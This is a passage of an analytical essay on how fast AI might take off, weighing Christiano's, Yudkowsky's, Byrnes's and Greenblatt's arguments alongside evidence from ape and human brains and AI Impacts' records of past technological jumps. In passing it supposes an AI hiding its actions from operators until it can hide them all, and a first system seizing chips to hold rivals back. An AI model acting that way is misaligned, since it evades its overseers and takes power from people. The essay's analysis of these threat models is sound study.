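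AI Impacts makes a similar argument with an invented example about guns. Suppose a gun is a hundred times more useful if its bullets travel just over 500 metres a second than if they travel just under. Manufacturers stuck at 100 metres a second will spend up to nearly a hundred times as much to reach 500. When one succeeds, bullet speed jumps, but the much better gun also has a much higher price, so value for money hardly changes. AI Impacts presents this as theory and doesn't know how well history supports it.

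The argument works best when people know roughly what to spend the money on. A gunmaker, for example, can pay for more powder and stronger barrels. But a company can't spend in proportion to the value of an idea it hasn't had, although many companies trying many ideas may find a weak form of it.

The argument also assumes that people are trying to get the thing in question. Alexander imagines a company that designs brilliant products but has forgotten to set up a sales department. When it sets one up, sales go from almost nothing to millions overnight. Christiano thinks evolution could leave such an opportunity unused, since it was not selecting apes for science or technology. He thinks AI companies competing for customers would not leave it unused. According to Alexander, Christiano still gives a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

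### Thresholds

In September 2021 Yudkowsky worked through Christiano's essay section by section, and the two then discussed it. In the transcript, which MIRI posted that November (MIRI 2021; Yudkowsky and Christiano 2021), Yudkowsky accepts that something slightly worse usually comes first, but he thinks it may come only an hour earlier. An hour before physicists in Chicago started the first nuclear reactor, their pile of uranium and graphite could almost sustain a chain reaction but was useless as a source of power.

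The mathematics of a chain reaction shows how a small change in design can have a huge effect. If each generation of neutrons is *k* times as large as the last, then *N* neutrons become *N* × *k*^*n* after *n* generations. After 10,000 generations, a million neutrons would become about 45 if *k* is 0.999, but about 22 billion if *k* is 1.001. Yudkowsky uses these two values of *k* to answer Christiano's remark that AI will be mediocre at improving itself before it is great at it. Even if there is a mediocre stage, it could last only days.

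He adds that a system with 19 of the 20 necessary insights may not have 95% of the ability. AlphaGo added little to the AI technology it used, but it broke the trend in Go performance. Also, 95% of an ability does not always bring 95% of the results. For example, an AI that can hide 95% of its actions from its operators has a reason to wait until it can hide them all.

For similar reasons, Yudkowsky expects no warning from economic statistics. Designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day changes little if trials and approvals take up the rest of the time, and a government can keep self-driving cars off the road even after they work. He mainly expects growth to stay near 5% a year until "everybody falls over dead". Alexander illustrates the point with an imaginary AI whose IQ triples every year. Going from 5 to 15 leads to a paper in a minor journal, while going from 66 to 200 changes society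 completely, although the rate of progress is the same.

These replies weaken Christiano's second premise more than his first. They show how steady technical progress could lead to sudden effects, so the existence of an earlier design is not reassuring by itself. Step 2 depends on whether the earlier system already does part of the later one's work and for how long, but Christiano gives only the order of events, not the time between them.

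Yudkowsky's business examples are less convincing. He says that no cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin had 95% of its ideas and 10% of its transactions. That may be true, but Bitcoin itself started with a handful of users and took years to matter. Its lack of a close precursor supports step 2, but it doesn't support step 3 because it started small.

Yudkowsky partly anticipates this. He finds it very plausible that the first general AI would be weaker than a person, but asks what happens when its owners give it a hundred times as much computing power. He sketches such a system with several parts, including perception, a library of concepts, and memories for events and skills, with some reflection added. This is still a list of parts, as it was in 2002, although he says the real recipe may be simpler. He challenges Christiano to describe an AI that is general enough to double the world economy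 in four years, but that nobody could make more general during those four years.

The two men also traded analogies. Alexander calls this "reference class tennis" and parodies it by arguing that AI will be slow because its metal case makes it like a turtle. If AI resembles the nuclear bomb, its progress will be sudden, and if it resembles ships or chess programs, its progress will be gradual, but no one can tell from the analogy alone which it resembles. To get further, someone has to describe the missing method.

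### A brain in a box

Steven Byrnes, who studies how AI built on the brain's principles might work and how to make it safe, argues in *Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025) that large language models (LLMs) are the wrong kind of algorithm for general intelligence. He says they can't, for example, write a business plan, found a company and bring it to a billion dollars of yearly revenue with nobody stepping in. Humans manage such projects without any outside intelligence keeping them on track. Byrnes expects that LLMs never will, whatever engineers add to them, but he states this as a belief and does not argue for it in the essay. He does argue that a better algorithm exists, since the human cortex already runs one.

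Byrnes thinks the algorithm he has in mind could take on a new job without any person or AI first doing research to adapt it. A person steering an unfamiliar robot by remote control gets better within hours, without a research project, and a machine with the simple core would learn robotics or industrial design in the same way. Economists, by contrast, tend to assume that people must do research and development before AI can work in a new field, and many AGI researchers expect AIs to take over that research.

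His estimates are extreme. He guesses that training a system to human level, running at human speed, would take about one consumer gaming graphics card, or a thousandth of the training compute that went into LLMs in 2022. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, so his figure comes to about 2 × 10^22. In practice, he expects developers to use something like ten data-centre chips and finish a run in perhaps two weeks. A compute multiplier of 1,000 would understate his view, because he thinks LLMs would never reach human level with any amount of compute.

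He then estimates that getting from the new approach's first impressive result to superintelligence would take 0 to 30 person-years of research. By superintelligence he means AI that figures things out much better and faster than people in essentially every field. In his reading of *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario in which progress comes through LLMs, the same stretch takes millions of person-years. Fifteen people could do 30 person-years of research in two years, which is also his upper limit for the calendar time. At the lower limit, a single training run would produce both the first impressive result and superintelligence, perhaps within the same week.

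However, Byrnes doesn't claim that anyone could build superintelligence from nothing in thirty person-years. He expects the approach to need a lot of work before it becomes impressive at all. He guesses that it will arrive in 5 to 25 years, but says that nobody knows.

He expects so little work at the end because his brain-like AI would learn differently from LLMs. LLMs imitate human text, which quickly gives them human skills but leaves it unclear how they could go far beyond what people already know. His AI would have to learn from scratch, as the program AlphaZero did in chess and Go by playing against itself. He thinks any obstacle serious enough to stop it above human level would already have stopped it below that level. Once it reached human level, developers could give it more artificial neurons, more speed and stronger curiosity, or let copies merge what they had learned.

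This makes his takeoff different from Yudkowsky's, because it doesn't depend on AI improving itself. He explains the difference with a formula of Bostrom's:

rate of improvement in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance.

Optimisation power is the effort and skill put into improving a system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Forecasters who expect a fast takeoff from LLMs usually assume that recalcitrance is high and rising, but that AIs doing research raise optimisation power even faster. Byrnes expects recalcitrance to be low once researchers have the right method, in which case a small human team would be enough for a fast takeoff.

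### Four objections

Byrnes first considers the objection that somebody would already have found such a powerful method if it existed. He concedes that extremely profitable inventions rarely turn up many years after they became possible, but he offers a few exceptions: wheels on suitcases, the original Bitcoin, an unusually shaped baseball bat from 2025, and arguably nuclear chain reactions. He also mentions the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers that remains unproven despite a million-dollar prize. That doesn't mean the proof must be long, since many proofs that look elegant afterwards took enormous effort to find.

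The comparison shows that a simple idea can be hard to find, but not that the algorithm for general intelligence is simple. Nobody knows whether the Riemann Hypothesis has a short proof either. The suitcase and the baseball bat are weak support. People overlooked them partly because few were looking and little was at stake, whereas companies now spend billions on AI. Byrnes's better evidence is that decades of well-funded neuroscience have not explained how the cortex works.

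Others object that LLMs will reach superintelligence before any rival approach gets started. Byrnes disagrees, and says that everyone should find out fairly soon. His whole argument depends on his being right about this. If LLMs do reach superintelligence first, a simpler method might still exist, but it would arrive in a world that already had superintelligence.

A third objection is that a new approach would just be another kind of machine learning. Byrnes objects to the word "just" because learning algorithms can perform very differently with the same compute. He cites the different scaling curves of LSTMs and transformers as a mild example. He is right that calling an approach machine learning doesn't establish how well it would perform, but we can't infer the size of the next improvement from the difference between two known methods.

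The last objection is that LLMs will discover the new method themselves, as part of a steady process of AI improving AI. Byrnes expects them to help only as other research tools do, but he doesn't much care either way because he is interested in what happens after the discovery. Whether LLMs make the discovery matters a lot, though, for whether AI would suddenly be beyond human reach. LLMs able to discover a new theory of learning would already be very capable, and people would have them available when the new system appeared. Step 4 counts such systems among the tools people can use to catch up.

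### What would slow it down?

Christiano's argument suggests another problem for Byrnes. If extra speed, size and copying make AI much better, developers will use them early to make up for what the first versions lack. They would then have none left for a sudden jump at the end.

Byrnes replies that this can't be true of every ingredient. For progress to be gradual, some bottleneck would have to let the new approach do impressive things but keep it short of superintelligence after hundreds of person-years of work. He can't think of one. Even if researchers got stuck, he expects they would find the missing tricks in the 100,000 or so papers that already describe the brain in detail. In July 2026 he added that the long run of small improvements in LLMs doesn't show that brain-like AI would also improve gradually, because it came from features that brain-like AI would not share.

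Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied in the comments on Byrnes's essay that the first useful version of such an algorithm might need 1,000 times as much compute as a human brain uses in a lifetime, and that reducing this to the brain's level would take time. Meanwhile, developers would be limited by how fast they could enlarge their clusters, and eventually by how fast the world could make chips. He expects somebody to train a system that automates big parts of AI research, using a far larger cluster, more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card.

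He also doubts that a simple core would be quick to develop. He suggests that someone could explain much of how modern LLMs work in a 30-page guide, but that getting from the basic idea to today's models took many years. Another commenter asks why the brain's algorithm could not consist of, say, 20 innovations. A few of them might give a weak or very expensive AGI, and finding the rest could take a long time.

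Greenblatt uses AlphaZero to estimate how much compute it takes to cross the human range. Let *d* be the distance to cover, in standard deviations of skill among players, and *r* the number of standard deviations gained for each tenfold increase in compute. The compute has to grow by a factor of

10^(*d*/*r*).

He puts a skilled player about 2 standard deviations above the median and a strongly superhuman one about 7.5, so *d* is 5.5. His range for *r* in Go is 2 to 4, which gives factors between about 24 and 560. He rounds this range to 30 to 300. For AI in general, he expects *r* to be only about 1.2 near the level of the best humans. If that rate held over the whole distance, the factor would be about 38,000.

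How long this takes depends on how much hardware the first human-level system needs. If it needs one graphics card, 38,000 times as much hardware is a large data centre. Companies already own data centres of that size, so they could cross the range almost at once. If it needs the whole of the world's largest cluster, then at the 4.1-fold yearly growth in training compute given earlier, even a 30-fold increase would take about two and a half years, and a 38,000-fold increase would take seven and a half. Better algorithms would shorten both periods. Much of the disagreement between Byrnes and Greenblatt therefore depends on whether the new method first works on a small machine or only on an enormous one.

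They also disagree about imitation. Greenblatt thinks developers could get useful systems sooner by combining an early version of the new method with imitation of human data, or with LLMs themselves. Byrnes thinks imitation would get in the way. If Bob says something Alice doesn't understand, she asks what he means. A module in her brain that made her repeat it instead would hinder her learning. Greenblatt answers that engineers only have to find some use for human data, even if the brain's own algorithm couldn't use it directly. His argument seems stronger, since engineers have strong reasons to try every combination and need only one that works.

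Byrnes also has a subtler reply. He accepts that the AI he envisions will work badly before it works well, but he starts timing its progress only when it does something that LLMs can't. Since LLMs can already do so much, a new approach might go through most of its development without impressing anyone.

This explains how the new method could surprise people. But if LLMs are good enough that people overlook the new method's progress, they are also doing much of the work it would do, and the world has already adjusted to them. The same thing happened with AI Impacts' audio player, which replaced one almost as good. Byrnes compares LLMs to the Go programs that came before AlphaGo, and Greenblatt points out that this comparison implies LLMs would automate a large share of human work first. For Byrnes to be right about both the surprise and the size of the leap, LLMs would have to be strong enough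 to overshadow the new method but too weak to help people much against it.

Low training costs also affect step 5. Byrnes expects tens of thousands of people or groups to be able to train a superintelligence once the method is known, so no company or government could keep the technology to itself by controlling large data centres. He still believes the first system could gain a decisive strategic advantage, because it could use its early gains to seize more chips and hold rivals back. This conclusion holds only if the system does so before anyone else completes a training run, which he expects to take weeks.

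### Would a simple discovery be a sudden one?

Some years before Byrnes made his case, AI Impacts reviewed two arguments that bear directly on it. One, under the heading "one algorithm", is that a simple and valuable technology should arrive in one or a few very large steps. AI Impacts lists some reasons to think intelligence is simple, for example that evolution found it fairly quickly, and that the mental moves needed for Go might cover a large class of other intellectual work. Its main objection is that people have invented many simple things, but large jumps have been rare.

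AI Impacts therefore calls the argument weak. It would find the argument compelling if there were strong reason to think that intelligence is an especially simple innovation, even compared with other innovations, and evidence that very simple innovations tend to cause jumps. Byrnes's essay mainly addresses the first condition. For the second, he offers only a short list of exceptions, which he admits are rare.

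The other argument, "starting high", supports step 3. A new invention takes some measures from zero to a positive number at once. The first roller coaster did this for the joy people got from roller coasters, and the first aeroplane did it for the width of aeroplanes, which went from zero to forty feet. AGI might likewise start high on a measure that nobody had thought to track. AI Impacts replies that if the measure mattered, people would usually have made progress on something broader already. For example, an AI whose new talent could transform the economy would show up as a jump in the ability to turn resources into profit, and people have long pursued profit.

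It says that any given technology is unlikely to start high on an interesting measure, and that there is no sign AGI would be an exception. It says this view would change given a counterexample, historical evidence that technologies of great eventual value tend to start high, or a better argument about AGI in particular. It also describes the whole topic as an open question and notes that many thinkers disagree with its view.

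The reply about broader measures is good, but it shows only that if AGI started at a high level, something people already measure would jump. Someone who expects the jump can accept that. AI Impacts' main evidence is that such jumps have been rare, so its conclusion is only as strong as the comparison between AGI and other technologies.

Deep learning may already be the simple core. A critic in the comments on Byrnes's essay gives this idea some support, arguing that several rivals to the transformer perform about as well as it does but not much better, which suggests that most of the gains come from scale. The basic recipe of deep learning is also short. But if rival designs all level off together, it could equally be because they share a weakness that a different approach would not have.

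### What each side has yet to show

Advocates of a sudden discovery need to explain why a partial version of the algorithm would be of so little use, even when a rich company runs it on a huge cluster and attaches an LLM to it. Byrnes's example of the brain shows that the complete algorithm works, but not how useful part of it would be to an engineer. Yudkowsky's chain reaction analogy describes what a threshold would look like if there were one, but nobody has derived one from a theory of how thinking works.

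Gradualists such as Christiano have to show that the bottleneck would last. The bottleneck Greenblatt proposes would last for years only if the first useful version of the algorithm needed a great deal of compute, and he gives no independent reason to think an unknown method would. The gradualist argument also requires the weak version to be useful enough for people to recognise what it is. Otherwise it would give little warning.

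If a system unlike LLMs did moderately useful general work for several years, at great expense, that would be strong evidence against Byrnes. If he is right, there should be no comparable early sign, because the new approach should look unimportant until about two years before superintelligence, or less. His claim that LLMs will stall can be tested sooner.

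## Evidence from the evolution of brains

Evolution has already produced general intelligence, so both sides of the argument over whether it has a simple core draw evidence from the brain. The only large gap in general intelligence observed so far is between humans and other apes. It seems to have opened after small changes in genes and anatomy, and chimpanzees have no prospect of closing it.

### The argument from chimpanzees

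In *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, Yudkowsky describes human brains as "effectively discontinuous" with chimpanzee brains, although the two species share 95% of their genetic material and separated only a few million years ago. Humans have since built cities and visited the Moon, which chimpanzees could not do even with another thousand years. If a few changes to an ape's brain could produce that difference in ability, a few changes to an AI algorithm might put machines as far above people as people are above chimpanzees.

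Yudkowsky also explained why the species left behind could not simply adopt the improvement. In a discussion titled *How is this not a surface analogy?*, he pointed out that a person can't readily install a better brain algorithm or faster neurons. Doing so would require technology so advanced that an AI could use the same resources to build a much better brain from scratch. This only partly supports step 4, because people might still use the method as a tool.

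The genetic similarity is weaker evidence than it sounds, because two species can share 95% of their DNA and still differ by a complicated redesign. The human genome has about three billion letters, each carrying two bits of information, so 5% of it is 150 million letters, or about 37 megabytes. Most of that probably has nothing to do with thinking, but even a hundredth of it would hold as much text as a short novel.

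Yudkowsky himself guesses that the redesign was complicated. He attributes the gap to "a whole bag of design improvements" in which one thing led to another. For example, apes that got better at modelling each other may then have got better at modelling themselves. A chain like this could run quickly once started, but it is not much like discovering one algorithm.

### Counting neurons

The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel has argued that the human brain is not a redesign. Her laboratory breaks brain tissue down into a liquid of free-floating cell nuclei and counts the nuclei. In a chapter of *In the Light of Evolution* (2013), she reviews results for more than 30 species from three orders of mammals.

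In rodents, brain mass grows roughly as the number of neurons to the power 1.5, so a brain with ten times as many neurons is about 35 times as heavy. In primates, mass grows almost in proportion to the number of neurons, so a brain with ten times as many is only 10 or 11 times as heavy. A rodent brain as heavy as a human's, at 1.5 kilograms, would have about 12 billion neurons. The human brain has 86 billion on average, which is what the primate pattern predicts for its size. The human cortex, the folded outer layer, makes up most of the brain's mass but contains only 20–25% of its neurons, as in most other mammals.

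Herculano-Houzel suggests that people may be cleverer than other apes simply because they have more neurons. She estimates that chimpanzees have 28 billion and gorillas 33 billion, so people would have about three times as many. She predicted the ape figures from the primate rule rather than counting the neurons.

She also explains why other apes did not evolve such large brains. A billion neurons use about 6 kilocalories a day, so a human brain needs about 516, a quarter of what the whole body uses. An ape that added 60 billion neurons would need another 360 kilocalories a day, although it already spends much of its time feeding. Cooked food provides more energy and takes less time to eat, so fire may have made the larger brain possible. If so, ape brains stayed smaller for lack of calories, and the human brain could evolve without a new method of thinking.

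Estimates from skull size put *Australopithecus* and its close relatives at 27–35 billion neurons, most early species of *Homo* at 50–60 billion, *Homo erectus* at 62 billion, and Neanderthals and *Homo heidelbergensis* at 76–90 billion. This series bears on step 2 because evolution built slightly worse versions of the human brain first. The gap between people and chimpanzees looks like a leap partly because every species in between has died out.

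The same series is some evidence against the view that the number of neurons explains everything. By these estimates, Neanderthals had as many neurons as living people do, yet they never built a city, and neither did our own species for most of its existence.

Neuron counts also don't show how the cells connect or learn, so they can't settle whether Yudkowsky is right in *New report*, the outline of a long paper on the subject, that most of the difference between *Australopithecus* and modern humans was probably improved software. Neuroscientists also disagree about whether every part of the brain simply grew. *The prefrontal cortex*, a review of research on monkeys and people, finds that the front of the brain has much the same functions in both, but that its foremost area is far more developed in humans. Neuroscience News' *Total Number of Neurons, Not Enlarged Prefrontal Region* reports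 work directed by Herculano-Houzel in which the prefrontal region as a whole had the same share of neurons in humans as in other primates. These findings could both be right, since a small area can change a lot without altering the total for its region.

### Toddlers and apes

If people are apes with more general brainpower, they should outperform other apes by about the same amount on every kind of task. Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, tested this on 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half. The apes had grown up in close contact with people in sanctuaries and a care centre. Each participant spent three to five hours, over several days, on ten tasks about the physical world and six about other minds. The table gives the share of correct answers, overall and on four of the tasks.

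| | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| All physical tasks | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| All social tasks | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Reaching a reward with a stick | 23% | 74% | 38% |
| Finding a reward from the noise it makes | 85% | 61% | 56% |
| Solving a problem after watching someone else solve it | 86% | 10% | 7% |
| Working out what somebody was trying to do | 85% | 59% | 56% |

Herrmann and colleagues concluded that humans have special skills for learning from others, and that children use these skills to acquire everything else. They expect a child who grew up outside any culture would develop few distinctively human abilities.

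The paper also suggests that people may be better at reasoning about unseen causes in general, including the thoughts of others. The children did better than the apes on physical tasks that required judging a hidden cause before anyone touched anything. Humans designed and ran all the tests, but this probably matters less than it might seem, because earlier studies with the same social tasks found no sign that apes did better with their own kind.

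The difference in ages matters more here, because the children were toddlers and the chimpanzees were ten years old on average. The researchers sensibly chose young children to exclude the effects of schooling, but equal scores at that age don't prove that adult humans and chimpanzees have equal general ability. The experiment is evidence against humans having a large lead in general brainpower from the start, but they could still gain one as their brains mature.

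### More capacity or a better way of learning?

Cantlon and Piantadosi (2024), in *Uniquely human intelligence arose from expanded information capacity*, argue that a general increase in information capacity is enough to explain language, mathematics, tool-making and other distinctively human abilities. By information capacity they mean how much information a mind can store and pass between its parts in a given time. They reject "silver bullet" theories, which attribute these abilities to one special mechanism, such as grammar or reasoning about other minds.

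If they are right, other animals should partly succeed at tasks once thought uniquely human, and they often do. Chimpanzees can't usually match one relation to another, as in "dog is to doghouse as bird is to birdhouse", but those that have learned tokens for "same" and "different" can. Crows and their relatives do about as well as monkeys on several tests, and their brains have about as many neurons for their size. The chimpanzees' tokens show that a tool can close part of a gap in ability, which supports people's chances under step 4. However, people had to invent the tokens and teach the chimpanzees to use them.

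Species also differ in how quickly they learn very simple tasks. In one task, the subject sees three objects and has to pick the odd one out. Monkeys took 3,508 trials to reach 90% accuracy and chimpanzees took 2,208. Children aged three to five took 203 on average, and six-year-olds took 96. Memory differs too. People can learn 2,500 pictures in about five hours, while baboons took three to five years to learn 3,500 to 5,000.

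These numbers are consistent with greater capacity, but a better learning algorithm would also reduce the number of examples needed. Young children needed about an eleventh as many trials as chimpanzees, while human brains have only about three times as many neurons. This could be because learning speed rises faster than capacity, because humans have a better algorithm, or because the children had language and could tell themselves to look for the odd one. Measurements of learning speed can't separate these causes.

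Cantlon and Piantadosi also explain how a small increase in memory capacity could cause a qualitative change in what a learner can do. Someone who sees AB, or ABA, has no reason to suspect repetition. The pattern appears only with ABAB, so a learner who can hold only three items in mind will never find it. More generally, a rule is worth having only if it takes less space to state than the data it describes. When they compared every possible short sequence with the shortest program that would produce it, they found that learners needed to hold more than four or five items before such rules became available. With less memory, even a perfect learner could do no better than memorise. Analogies and sentences within sentences also need at least four parts.

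The four-item argument shows that a threshold can exist without a new algorithm. The supporting theorem from computer science is less relevant. It says that if a computer's memory grows more slowly than log(log *n*) as the length *n* of its input grows, the computer can recognise only the simplest class of patterns. But a brain has a fixed amount of memory, however long the sentence it hears, so the theorem puts people and apes in the same class. The four-item argument is better because it applies to the small memories that animals have.

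### Does the cortex run one algorithm?

Human and ape brains might still share a simple core, whatever separates the two. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes treats the cortex as more or less one learning algorithm, repeated throughout. The idea goes back to the neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle, who found that the cortex has a similar layered structure everywhere.

*The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, collects the evidence. In a 2000 experiment, Sharma and colleagues rerouted nerves from ferrets' eyes to the part of the cortex that normally handles hearing. That region developed the edge-detecting cells typical of visual cortex and let the animals see, though not as well as usual. Some blind people find their way by clicking their tongues and listening for the echoes, and brain scans show that they process the echoes mainly in regions that sighted people use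 for vision. The essay adds that the genome is too small to specify every connection in a large brain, so it must describe a module and repeat it.

The psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby popularised the opposing theory that evolution equipped the mind with many specialised programs for tasks like recognising faces and choosing mates. Anatomists find the same regions doing the same jobs in nearly every human brain. This fits specialised programs, but it also fits a single algorithm whose parts each receive the same kind of input in everyone.

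Cell counts provide another objection. In 1980 Rockel and colleagues reported about 147,000 neurons under every square millimetre of cortex in various mammals, and many models of brain evolution assumed that this number was constant. Herculano-Houzel later found that it varies at least threefold among primates. *Distribution of neurons in functional areas of the mouse cerebral cortex*, which covers 18 areas in four mice, found that the number also differs between zones of the cortex within a single species. So the cortex is less uniform than Mountcastle's followers supposed. However, areas with different numbers of neurons could still learn by the same rule, just as a computer program can run on machines of different sizes.

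The evidence for a common learning rule seems fairly good, although nobody has identified the rule. It supports step 1 by suggesting that there is a general method engineers have yet to find. But it does not help explain why people are ahead of chimpanzees, because chimpanzees, ferrets and mice also have a cortex. If all these species run the same algorithm, it existed for many millions of years before human intelligence evolved. Engineers who found it might begin with a machine no smarter than a mouse, and they would then need to discover how much it improves with size.

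### Knowledge that accumulates

According to Harvard Magazine's *What Makes Humans Smart?* (2023), Joseph Henrich, a biological anthropologist at Harvard, argues that human brilliance emerges from sharing information within communities and across generations rather than from individual brainpower. The paper *What Makes Us Smart?* (2023) likewise credits shared knowledge over innate brainpower for achievements such as vaccines and air travel.

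Simple arithmetic shows how this could produce a leap. Suppose each generation keeps a share *r* of what the last one knew and adds a fixed amount *a* of its own. Knowledge then levels off at

*a* / (1 − *r*).

If children retain half of what their parents knew, the group's knowledge never exceeds 2*a*. At 90% it reaches 10*a*, and at 99% it reaches 100*a*. If nothing is lost, knowledge grows without limit. In this model, a modest improvement in learning from others makes the group many times more capable, even though nobody gets better at inventing things. Toddlers beat chimpanzees by 86% to 10% on the task that tested learning from others.

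Archaeology offers some support. *Humans 40,000 y ago developed a system of conventional signs* (2026) analyses sequences of marks that early hunter-gatherers made in Central Europe. The marks had roughly the same information capacity as the earliest forerunner of cuneiform writing, which appeared in Mesopotamia more than 30,000 years later. This capacity is only an upper limit on what the marks could have conveyed, so they may have meant much less. Still, the comparison suggests that humans had the brains for writing long before they invented it, and that something other than brainpower delayed it.

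Culture can't be the whole explanation, because apes who live among people don't absorb it. One project gave a bonobo and a child similar experience of language from the age of three months. Cantlon and Piantadosi report that over nine months of tests at about age two, the child's average utterance grew from 1.9 meaningful units to 3.2, while the bonobo's stayed at about 1.15. The bonobo understood much longer sentences than he could produce, but he still fell behind. Something in the child lets her absorb her culture, and Henrich's argument doesn't establish whether this is a new algorithm, more capacity or a stronger interest in other people.

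### What each explanation implies for AI

The explanations can be combined, and probably should be. Taken one at a time, they lead to different expectations about machines.

| What made the difference | What to expect from AI | How those left behind could catch up |
|---|---|---|
| A new algorithm | A sudden jump when somebody makes the equivalent change | Only by getting the new method |
| More of the same tissue | Large gains as systems grow, without any discovery | By adding hardware, which is easy for machines and hard for brains |
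| Accumulated culture | Little from one isolated system, perhaps much more when many systems share what they learn | By learning from whoever is ahead |

Only the first of these supports the full claim directly. The second could still produce a quick change, because engineers can enlarge a machine much faster than evolution could enlarge a skull. A model three times the size needs about three times the training compute, or nine times if its training data grows in proportion. At the 4.1-fold yearly growth given earlier, compute would reach those levels in about nine and nineteen months. These figures are only a rough guide, because they treat neurons like the parts of an artificial network. A developer who could measure how ability grew with size would still have some warning, and competitors with similar hardware would be close behind.

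AI Impacts answers the argument from brain size in much the same way that Christiano's reasoning can be used to answer Byrnes. It argues that developers will have used the extra hardware early, so there will be no cheap way left to triple it. Brains had room to triple in size because scarce calories had kept them small. A company is unlikely to leave that much hardware unused unless a new algorithm suddenly makes its existing machines useful for something they couldn't do before, in which case the jump would come from the algorithm after all.

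The cultural explanation gives no single system a way to leap ahead, which may make it seem the most reassuring. Language models also start with most of what people have written down, so they already have much of the benefit that culture gave humans. But human teaching is slow and loses a great deal. If AI systems could copy a new skill to one another exactly, the share *r* in the model above would be close to 1, and people might fall behind a population of machines even if none of them was much cleverer than a person.

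### What evolution was selecting for

In reply to the whole argument, Christiano says that evolution was not selecting apes for science or technology, and AI Impacts agrees. Evolution favoured animals that survived and prospered socially in the short term. By that standard, early humans may not have been dramatically better than earlier hominids. On this view, someone who aimed at science from the beginning could have made a humanlike but somewhat less capable creature with a chimpanzee-sized brain. AI companies do aim at useful abilities, so their systems should pass through a similar stage.

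Dogs offer some support for this. They do worse than chimpanzees on physical tasks but, as Herrmann and colleagues note, better on social ones. For thousands of years, people have bred dogs to live with them. Selection for a particular ability can evidently produce it in an animal that is less capable in other ways.

Ape language projects are not a fair source of counterevidence, because they taught individual apes rather than selecting a species for language. The projects did aim at a human ability, and even after more than four years of training, the apes' utterances averaged only about 1.6 words. But a fair test would breed chimpanzees for language over many generations, and nobody has done that.

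Defenders of the analogy can point out that evolution was not selecting humans for science either. Byrnes notes that humans used the same brain design to invent farming, computers and rockets, none of which is obviously connected to life on the African savannah. A very general ability therefore arose as a by-product of selection for something else. A broad ability could also arise as a by-product when AI developers train systems on things they can score, such as predicting text or passing tests. This is a reasonable answer, but a company that sees a weak sign of a promising by-product can spend money on it the next day, whereas evolution has no way to identify one and pursue it.

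Another answer is that evolution was selecting for the relevant abilities all along. Good memory and quick learning help any animal that has to find food and deal with rivals. If Cantlon and Piantadosi are right, doing science requires only large amounts of both. In that case, apes fell short of humans because neurons use a lot of energy, which limited how many apes could support. This answer preserves the comparison between evolution and engineering, but it leaves no undiscovered algorithm to cause a sudden jump in AI.

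On balance, the reply considerably weakens the argument from chimpanzees. But like Christiano's argument about worse versions, it includes no estimate of how long a weaker form would last, and we can't convert a few million years of evolution into months of engineering.

### What a single case can show

The human brain shows that a machine made of cells can do everything people do on roughly 25 watts, or about 516 kilocalories a day. Other apes have similar anatomy but will never understand human work, so a similar gap between AI and people cannot be ruled out in principle.

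Judging how often such gaps occur is much harder. On any planet, the first species able to ask about the gap will be the one that has just crossed it, so it can infer little about the odds from its own success. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* also questions the usual assumption that human intelligence is unique in evolutionary history. Brain size, childhood, language and culture all changed in the same lineage, and nobody can rerun its history changing only one of them to measure its effect.

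The comparison is even weaker when people are on the lower side. Chimpanzees did not design the first humans, test them, or control their food supply, so we can infer little about step 5 from their position. The threshold that people crossed may also be the only one. If a mind needs to hold about four items before it can learn rules and use written notes, notes can then partly substitute for a larger memory. This would be a plausible mechanism for Deutsch's single threshold, with Vinge's dog below it and people above.

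Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, proposed that each side should draw a curve of how ability grows with added investment in thinking, and state which observations would prove its curve wrong. Living apes provide very few points for such a curve. A curve that levels off just above the human brain and one that climbs ever more steeply can both pass through the points for chimpanzees, with 28 billion neurons, and humans, with 86 billion.

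## Evidence from past technologies and algorithms

Evolution has produced one clear case of a species far surpassing its relatives. Engineers have improved thousands of technologies, and records for many of these technologies show how often a single advance broke the trend of improvement.

### Measuring a jump

AI Impacts searched for such breaks in *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which it last revised substantially in April 2020. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* describes the procedure. The researchers collected about ninety suggestions of technologies that might have jumped. For some of them, they chose something to measure, such as how much cotton one person could clean in a day, and gathered its past values. They then estimated the earlier rate of progress, usually treating growth as either linear or exponential. For linear growth, the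 size of a jump is

jump in years = (new value − last value) / earlier yearly rate − years since the last value.

Suppose a measure stood at 600 five years ago and had been rising by 2 a year. If a new machine raises it to 800, that is 100 years of progress in 5 years, or a 95-year jump. The formula subtracts the years that have passed, so a century's worth of progress after a century of stagnation does not count as a jump.

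Superconductors are an example of a technology that improved suddenly. They carry electricity without resistance, but only when they are very cold. Physicists found the first one in 1911 and then slowly found others that worked at higher temperatures. By 1986 the record was around 30 kelvin (degrees above absolute zero), and it had been rising by 0.41 kelvin a year. In 1987 a ceramic called YBCO worked at about 90 kelvin. That 60-kelvin gain would have taken about 146 years at the old rate but took only one, so the jump was equal to about 145 years of progress, using these rounded figures. AI Impacts estimates 140.

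A worse version, a related ceramic, set the record in 1986. It was only slightly better than the older materials, but it provided a year's warning. The discovery also didn't put its finders out of reach, since other materials of the same family raised the record to about 125 kelvin by 1988.

### Ten clear jumps

AI Impacts examined 38 trends and found 88 jumps of more than ten years' progress, including 39 of more than a hundred years. Many occurred in trends too patchy to show what to expect next, so the researchers also judged whether each jump clearly departed from an established trend. Ten events produced jumps of more than a century that did. Katja Grace's *Discontinuous progress in history* (2020) describes these events.

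| Advance | What jumped | Years of earlier progress |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of the tallest structure | More than 1,000 |
| The ship *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Size of the largest ship | About 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | The same | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Height reached by a man-made object | 227 |
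| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Longest bridge span | More than 100 |
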